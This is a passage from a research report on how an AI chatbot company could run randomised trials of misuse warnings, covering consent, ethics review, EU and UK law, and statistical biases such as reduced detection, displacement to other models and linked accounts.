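| Sexual images of children | No; vary only the wording |
| Suicide or self-harm | No; these users need help, and a warning about misuse would be the wrong message |
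| Weapons capable of mass killing, or signs of an attack | No; staff should review the case at once |

The case for excluding requests for sexual images of children from the trial is especially strong, because warnings about these images also offer help. Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* describes two years of warnings on services that work with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. OpenAI is among the companies that have used these warnings. The services showed about 70 million warnings, and 682,730 people clicked through to Stop It Now, a support service. At that rate, withholding 10,000 warnings would mean about 100 fewer visits to Stop It Now.

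The company should also leave out accounts that it knows or believes belong to children. If someone in any group shows signs of planning an attack during the trial, staff should respond as they normally would, including by calling the police, and that person's results should stay in the analysis.

With these exclusions, the trial would cover only spam, fraud and minor violations, so it could not show whether a warning would influence somebody planning a shooting.

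### Consent

Researchers normally ask people before experimenting on them, but asking first would ruin this trial. If the company invited flagged users to join a study of people likely to commit fraud, the invitation would act as a warning, and the control group would receive it too. The users who agreed would also probably include few fraudsters.

Takano and colleagues relied on Pigg Party's terms of service and privacy policy to inform players that CyberAgent used their records for research and for preventing violations. Few people read such documents, and those who do would not learn from a sentence about research that they might be part of an experiment.

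A chatbot company could do better by telling all its users, some weeks before the trial, that it tests different safety messages and studies the results. Users could then refuse to have their records included in the research, although they could not opt out of monitoring. They would have to refuse before the company assigned the groups, so that the warning could not affect who dropped out. This is still weaker than individual consent, but ethics committees can sometimes waive that requirement when the risk is small and the study would otherwise be impossible. A trial of mild messages about spam would have a reasonable case for a waiver, and a much stronger one than a trial that threatened people over serious crimes.

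After the trial, the company should explain it publicly. If it wrote only to the control group, it would be telling thousands of people, most of them probably innocent, that software had flagged them as likely offenders.

### Protecting people who were wrongly flagged

If 10% of users would have a recorded violation without a warning, about 18,000 of the 20,000 people sent each message would have had none even without it. Some of them may have broken the rules unnoticed, but many did nothing wrong. The trial should measure how the warning affects them as carefully as it measures violations.

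To check whether the suspension message harms innocent users, reviewers could read a random sample of conversations from before the flag, without knowing which group each user is in, and judge who was probably innocent. The researchers could then compare those users across the groups. If innocent people who received the message ask fewer legitimate questions about computer security, or cancel their subscriptions more often, the message has done harm even if fraud has fallen. By the same formula, about 8,200 users per group would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 6% in the share who leave the service. All of them would have to be probably innocent users, so the company might use a cheaper measure for everyone and ask reviewers to read fewer conversations in more depth.

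Careful wording can limit the harm to users who are warned by mistake. No message in the five-group trial states that the user is suspected of anything. Each message should also include a link to a form for users who think they received it by mistake, and staff should read the responses.

Being flagged can harm users more than the warning message does, as may have happened with Chicago's list of high-risk residents. The company should therefore keep the trial's flags from other companies, the police and its own staff who ban accounts. Those staff could still act on violations found through ordinary monitoring.

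### Independent review

The company would be testing its own product on people who did not individually agree to take part, so someone outside the company should be able to refuse permission. In the Pigg Party study, the ethics committee reviewed only the data analysis. The Ahmia study is a better precedent because Ó Ciardha and colleagues obtained approval from a regional ethics committee in Finland on 16 June 2025, a week before their observation period began.

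A committee should review a chatbot trial before any account is assigned to a group. A separate monitoring board that sees results as they come in could stop one of the messages if it seemed to increase violations or drive innocent users away. The plan has to specify how strong the evidence must be to stop a message, because a board that looked every week and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 would often stop by mistake.

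Outside researchers should also have a say in what the trial compares. Takano and colleagues considered testing other messages and risk models, but used only one of each because CyberAgent wanted to limit the risk to its business. An AI company might want to leave out the threat of suspension, or to publish nothing if the warnings failed. Its agreement with the researchers should settle both matters before the trial starts.

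### EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not forbid such a trial, but the company needs a lawful basis for using people's data. It would probably rely on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse, which it must weigh against users' rights. Users can object to this kind of processing. The lawful basis is a separate requirement from consent to take part in research, so meeting one does not meet the other.

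Conversations often reveal someone's health, sex life or political opinions. The regulation protects such information more strictly, and a legitimate interest alone does not justify using it. Information about criminal offences also has special protection, which might extend to a score for suspected fraud. The safest course is to give the researchers only what they need, such as each account's group, score, dates and violations, with no names and as few conversations as possible.

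The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. A mild warning probably wouldn't have such an effect, but an automatic suspension might. Because the trial would profile users on a large scale, the company would almost certainly have to complete a formal assessment of the risks to them first.

The EU's AI Act may also apply to predicted flags, because it bans using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Lawyers would need to determine how far the ban applies to a company that polices its own service. A score based on users' actions on the service is legally safer than one based on their personal characteristics.

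### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online services and places extra duties on the largest. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT creates for society.

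It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, while most people use the chatbot without necessarily searching the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment.

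If the duties do cover conversations, the largest services would have to comply with Article 35 of the Act, which requires them to use measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and to consider their impact on fundamental rights. A company can hardly show that its warnings are effective without testing them. But if it lists warnings among its measures against a serious risk, it will need a good reason to withhold them from some users. A short trial with a small control group would be easier to defend than a long one.

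Article 23, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to warn users before suspending them for frequently posting manifestly illegal content. It covers platforms that publish what their users provide, so it probably does not apply to private chatbot conversations. Where it does apply, the company could not suspend someone in the no-message group for such content without warning them first.

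The Act may also make it easier for outsiders to check the results. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers can request data from the largest services to study these risks and judge whether the company's measures are adequate. They could ask for records of a trial that OpenAI had run, but this right would not let them make the company assign users at random.

### Ofcom's codes

The UK's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. According to *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot, does not search several websites or databases and cannot generate pornography. This may change. The government opened a seven-week consultation in December on requiring more chatbots to protect people from illegal content, according to the Department for Digital,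 Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

A chatbot that searches the web may have to follow the rules for search engines. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), a draft published in June, recommends that general search services with more than 7 million monthly UK users show a warning when the wording of a search clearly suggests that someone wants sexual images of children. The warning must be prominent, explain that the material is illegal and link to free help from a reputable organisation. The draft also recommends showing a helpline to people who search for information about suicide or self-harm.

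These recommendations are not strictly compulsory. According to an explanatory memorandum from the UK government, a company may do something else if it can show that the alternative is equally effective. To leave a control group unwarned, it would have to show that giving no warning is as effective as giving one, which nobody could know before the trial. Even a short delay would therefore be hard to defend on a service that the code covers.

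A company could still randomise the wording, provided that every version contains the required information, but this rules out some useful comparisons. Of the nine messages on Ahmia, only the two about the law said that the material was illegal, so the other seven would not meet the draft's standard on a large search engine. A company could put the same legal statement and link in every message and vary the rest.

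The draft also says services should not show these warnings for search terms with no obvious connection to such material. The recommended warning responds to what somebody has just typed, so sending a message to people with high risk scores would not satisfy the recommendation, however well the message worked.

The rules are still changing. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced tougher measures on 16 November 2026, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists draft amendments that went to the Secretary of State the same day. None of this prevents a British trial of warnings about spam or cheating, the misuses for which a control group would be most acceptable. Fraud is illegal content, so a company would have to check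 its other duties under the Act before leaving a control group unwarned about it.

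## Why measured misuse can fall when actual misuse does not

A company could run this trial as planned and still wrongly conclude that a warning works. The researchers count recorded violations, and a warning can reduce those without reducing misuse. A warning can also reduce misuse on the company's service while the same people continue misusing chatbots elsewhere.

### Misuse and detection

A provider records only the violations it detects. If *m* is the share of users who misuse the service and *d* is the chance that the provider detects a user who does, the share with a recorded violation is

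*r* = *md*.

Random assignment makes the groups about equal in both *m* and *d* at the start of the trial. The warning comes afterwards and can change either one.

Suppose 10% of users misuse the service in both the warned group and the control group, so the warning has no effect. The company detects 80% of the misusers in the control group. Some warned users become more careful about what they type, so the company detects only 65% of the misusers in the warned group. Recorded misuse is then 8% in the control group and 6.5% in the warned group. The company would report a 19% reduction even though actual misuse was the same in both groups.

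Statistical tests don't protect against this error. With 20,000 users in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million trials, and a larger trial would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

The next table compares this case with three others. In each pair of figures, the control group comes first.

| Case | Actual misuse | Chance of detection | Recorded misuse | Apparent reduction |
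|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only detection falls | 10%, 10% | 80%, 65% | 8%, 6.5% | 19% |
| Only misuse falls | 10%, 8.5% | 80%, 80% | 8%, 6.8% | 15% |
| Both fall | 10%, 8.5% | 80%, 65% | 8%, 5.5% | 31% |
| Misuse falls, detection rises | 10%, 8.5% | 80%, 94% | 8%, 8% | None |

As the second row shows, a company that misses a fifth of misusers in both groups still gets the right percentage reduction in misuse. The error arises when the share it misses differs between the groups. If detection rises among warned users, for example because staff look harder at their accounts, the error hides a real improvement.

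Medical trials can also miscount an outcome when the treatment affects how easily it is detected. *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments* (Heng and Shaw, 2022) discusses a large trial of finasteride, a drug meant to prevent prostate cancer. Doctors diagnosed the disease in 18.4% of the men who took the drug and 24.4% of those who took a placebo. But they diagnosed high-grade cancer in 6.4% of the first group and 5.1% of the second, so the drug appeared to prevent cancer overall while promoting its more dangerous form. Later studies suggested that diagnostic errors could explain this discrepancy. Some treatments change the size of an organ or the pattern of a tumour, which makes disease easier or harder to find even when neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug.

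A warning that mentions monitoring gives users more reason to hide what they are doing than a plain reminder of the rules does, so it is more likely to change how much misuse is detected. If the monitoring message produced fewer recorded violations in the five-group trial, the result would seem to support routine activity theory, but users might only have become more discreet.

The chance of catching a user also depends on how often they break the rules. If the company catches half of all violations, it will catch 97% of users who commit five but only 75% of users who commit two. A warning that persuaded every misuser to cut down from five violations to two would therefore reduce the share of users with a recorded violation by 23%, although just as many people would still be misusing the service. The warning would have reduced violations by 60%, but the trial's main outcome would wrongly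 suggest that it had stopped some people from misusing the service altogether.

Some recorded violations are mistakes. Suppose 10% of users misuse the service, and the company detects 80% of them but also wrongly records a violation by 2% of innocent users. Recorded misuse is then 9.8%. If a warning leads innocent users to word their requests more carefully and this halves the mistakes, recorded misuse falls by about 9%, to 8.9%, even though actual misuse has not changed.

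### Misuse that moves elsewhere

If warned users take their misuse elsewhere, known as displacement, the drop a service records may be accurate for that service but overstate the overall fall in misuse. A warned user can open another account, switch to another company's chatbot or download a model and run it privately, where no provider monitors the conversation. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of people who make sexual images of real people without consent, lists modified open-source models among their tools.

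Research on offline crime is fairly reassuring. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in particular situations. It found that displacement was the exception and, where it happened, was on average smaller than the reduction in crime. A later review, CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, found signs of some displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, but this count doesn't measure how much crime moved. Most of the 38 studies found crime moving to another place. Far less is known about offenders who change their methods or targets, and many of the studies had weak designs.

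A chatbot user can switch to a rival service in seconds, whereas a burglar who avoids one neighbourhood has to travel to another and learn his way around. But a warned user keeps the account, and so has less reason to leave than a banned one. Most of the online evidence concerns bans and closures, so warnings may cause less displacement than it suggests.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities, one supporting Donald Trump and one for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both set up their own websites after Reddit restricted one and banned the other. Between the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after, the number of people posting fell from about 80,000 to 38,500 in the Trump community and from about 18,100 to 2,300 in the other. The paper concludes that the moves reduced posting and recruitment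 in both, though the Trump community became more hostile. But the raw number of posts in the second community rose by about 15%.

*Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) reports that one set of Reddit bans sent so many people to a rival site, Voat, that its servers crashed. A study of Reddit alone would have missed this migration.

Displacement can also take several weeks to appear. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the booters returned, typically within a day, but attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. Measuring only those visits would have made the operation look like a great success. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, and part of that fall may have been a normal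 Christmas lull. Attacks recovered within about six weeks, so a trial that stopped counting after 28 days would have missed the recovery. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites visited more than one of them, so many customers probably already knew of alternatives.

Some users who leave a service later return. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that when internet companies disrupted Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, its users quickly moved to the messaging service Telegram but returned once the forum was available again. Warned chatbot users might likewise try a rival chatbot for a few weeks and then return, which would look as if the warning's deterrent effect had faded.

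The least encouraging study concerns AI-made sexual images of real people. In spring 2025, MrDeepfakes, a large site for these images, closed a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing them. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three other sites, using activity in each site's other pornography sections to estimate what would have happened without the closure and the bill. One site's section for these images gained about 737 more posts a week than expected. A 4chan board where most requests are for such images gained about 3,294 more, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.10). None of the seven measures showed a statistically clear fall.

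Displaced users probably do not explain the whole rise. MrDeepfakes received 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 130 a week, and the increase on the first site alone was more than five times that. That increase also began before the closure. Interest in these images was probably growing anyway, and users on another site may have changed how they labelled their posts. The study gives good reason to doubt that the closure reduced the activity, but it does not show how many people moved.

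A warning can do more harm than good even if only some users move to a model that refuses less often. Suppose a warning cuts forbidden requests on a company's service from 1,000 to 850, and 60 of the missing 150 go to a downloadable model. Total requests still fall by 9%. But if the company's model fulfils 10% of forbidden requests and the downloadable one fulfils 80%, the warning prevents 15 fulfilled requests on the company's service and adds 48 elsewhere. With these invented figures, the warning does net harm if 19 or more of the 150 requests move.

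### Bans and departures

Bans can make a control group look better behaved than it is, especially late in a trial.

Suppose each group contains 2,000 misusers, and each month the company bans half of those who misuse the service that month. In the control group, all 2,000 misuse it in the first month, and 1,000 are banned. In the warned group, the warning persuades 300 people to wait a month, so 1,700 misuse the service in the first month and 850 are banned. In the second month, the control group has 1,000 active misusers and the warned group has 1,150 (the 850 who kept their accounts and the 300 who waited). The warning appears to have increased misuse only because bans removed 150 more misusers from the control group.

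Counting everyone who has committed a violation since the start avoids this error. The count is 2,000 in each group, which correctly shows that the warning delayed misuse without preventing it. The bias is reversed if staff treat a warning as a first strike and ban warned users sooner. The warned group then has less time to commit violations, so a count of violations exaggerates the warning's effect.

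Users who leave voluntarily cause a similar problem. Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Ban*, tracked nearly 17,000 regular members of 15 communities that Reddit closed in 2020. After the closures, 15.6% of them stopped commenting on Reddit altogether. In 14 of the 15 communities, the people who left had written more toxic comments than those who stayed. Comparing all the original members with those who remained would therefore have made these departures look like improved behavior. Cima and colleagues instead compared the remaining users with their own earlier comments and found a 6.6% fall in toxicity.

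In a chatbot trial, intention-to-treat analysis includes users who leave the service but counts no violations for them after they leave. If 400 of the 2,000 misusers in the warned group left and the rest carried on as before, misuse on the service would fall by 20%. The fall in total misuse could be anywhere between 20%, if all 400 stopped, and zero, if they all continued on another service.

Measured misuse can also rise when a warning drives innocent users away. Suppose a group of 20,000 users includes 2,000 misusers, and a warning offends 1,800 of the 18,000 innocent users, who then leave. The misusers now make up 11% of active users instead of 10%, although their behavior hasn't changed. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this error because it divides by everyone originally assigned to the group.

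### People with accounts in both groups

Even a company that keeps linked accounts in the same group will miss some links, so it may warn a person on one account and not on another. Advertising researchers have the same problem when they randomly assign cookies instead of people. Coey and Bailey point out in *People and Cookies* that people whose cookies fall into different groups are partly treated and partly untreated.

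If the warning changes the person's behaviour on every account, the trial underestimates its effect. Suppose each person has two accounts, and a warning on either would prevent ten violations, five on each. Comparing warned and unwarned accounts would show a difference of only five. *The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (Lin and Misra, 2020) shows that under equal random assignment, the estimate is the true effect divided by the number of identities each person has, so with three accounts each it would be a third of the true effect.

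The error is more serious if people move their misuse to the unwarned account. Someone who commits five violations on each account might, after the warning, commit two on the warned account and eight on the other. The warned account then has 75% fewer violations than the unwarned one, but the person still commits ten in total. Lin and Misra found an error in the same direction in an online retailer's records, where treating each device as a separate customer inflated the estimated effects of advertising by 40% to 88%.

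This error may matter most for the people a company most wants to influence. *What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure* reports that people with cookies in both groups were more engaged and spent more than other customers. Committed misusers probably also have more accounts than casual ones, so a small number of people could cause much of the error.

### Harm too rare to count

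Common violations, such as spam, make up most of a trial's total. The person responsible for the Tumbler Ridge shooting would have added one user to such a count. Suppose that in a group of 20,000 users, 2,000 commit minor violations and two seek help with a serious attack. If a warning reduced the number of minor violators to 1,700 but the number seeking help with an attack rose to four, the company would report a 15% reduction in misuse. The two extra cases could easily be due to chance, but they could also do more damage than all the spam the warning prevented.

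If the warning has less effect on determined offenders, as routine activity theory predicts, a fall in total misuse overstates the harm it prevents. The serious cases alone are too few to show an effect in either direction. Even if researchers observe no cases among *n* people, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 20,000 users, that is one in 6,667, or 15 in 100,000 flagged accounts.

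Researchers can tell readers more by reporting each kind of violation separately and admitting that the trial cannot measure the rarest. If they instead combined all violations into one total and gave serious ones more weight, the result would depend on how many spam messages they considered equal to one planned attack.

### Checking the company's records

The best check on detection is for people to read a random sample of conversations from both groups, including those the classifier marked as harmless. To keep reviewers from learning who received a warning, the company has to remove the warning and any replies to it from the transcripts.

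In the worked example, suppose reviewers read the conversations of 2,000 users from each group and find 200 misusers in each. Of these, the company had recorded 160 in the control group and 130 in the warned group. If detection were equally good in both groups, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials, so a fairly small sample is enough to show that detection has fallen. Dividing each group's recorded misuse rate by its detection rate gives 10% for both, which is the true rate.

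But the corrected result is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 13% to an increase of about 15%. The sample was large enough to show that a 19% reduction was false, but not to rule out a smaller real one. Reviewing more users would narrow the interval, though it would take more staff time and intrude on more people's privacy.

The sample should also be random. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) describes a medical trial in which researchers had clinicians' reports and more accurate answers from some parents. The parents who answered were not a random sample, so the researchers needed extra assumptions to combine the two measures. A chatbot company already has the conversations and can choose its sample at random.

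A user who hides a harmful purpose well enough may fool human reviewers as well as classifiers, and reviewers cannot see what the user does on another service.

A second classifier could examine far more conversations than people can. The company should use it only for measurement, because users can learn what a classifier detects when it triggers blocks and suspensions. The company would still have to act if the second classifier found someone planning an attack. If the enforcement classifier showed a 19% reduction in misuse and the second one showed none, the researchers would have good reason to suspect that users were concealing misuse. A reduction in both would be weaker evidence that misuse had fallen, since two classifiers trained on similar examples may miss the same things.

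Linking more accounts, for example by device as well as by payment card, makes it less likely that the same person is in both groups. But Lin and Misra warn that incomplete linking can make the bias larger or even reverse its direction, and the people who try hardest to keep their accounts separate are the hardest to link. Shared devices and cards can also link family members who may have done nothing wrong. Lin and Misra suggest comparing larger groups that contain all of a person's accounts, such as everyone of the same age and sex in one postcode. This avoids identifying individuals but gives less precise estimates, and it fails if people give false details.

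Several AI companies could match their users through an independent body that returned only totals for each trial group, to see whether warned users misused other services more. The companies would need a legal basis for sharing the data, and the match would miss anyone who used different contact details on different services. It would also miss misuse of models that people run on their own computers.

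Takano and colleagues recommend measuring harm more directly, for example through players' reports of being victimised. Banks and police collect similar reports about fraud. These reports would still include fraud that began on a rival service, but victims seldom know whether the fraudster used a chatbot, so researchers could rarely link a report to one trial group.

### Bounds on the effect

When researchers cannot measure an error, they can calculate how much it could change the result. In the worked example, warned users had 19% fewer recorded violators. Suppose the researchers know only that the company detects between 60% and 90% of misusers in each group. The true effect could be anything from a 46% reduction to a 22% increase.

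Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds. If the researchers had evidence that the warning lowered the chance of detection by no more than a tenth, such as from 80% to 72%, misuse must have fallen by at least 10%. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) makes a similar point about studies in which researchers do not know how people came to receive a treatment. The data alone halve the range of possible effects, but the remaining range always includes zero, so researchers need further assumptions to establish whether the treatment helped or harmed.

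Researchers can also calculate how large the error would have to be to overturn the result. Heng and Shaw developed a method for finding the accuracy below which a trial's conclusion might change. In a simple comparison of rates, an apparent 19% reduction disappears if the warning lowers detection by 19%. The Pigg Party trial relied on moderators' records, so its combined two-week reduction of about 16% would disappear if moderators had caught 80% of unwarned violators but only 67% of warned ones. Takano and colleagues do not report how often moderators missed violations in either group. Their message was mild and mostly gave safety advice, so such a large change in detection is less likely than it would be after a threat to close the user's account.
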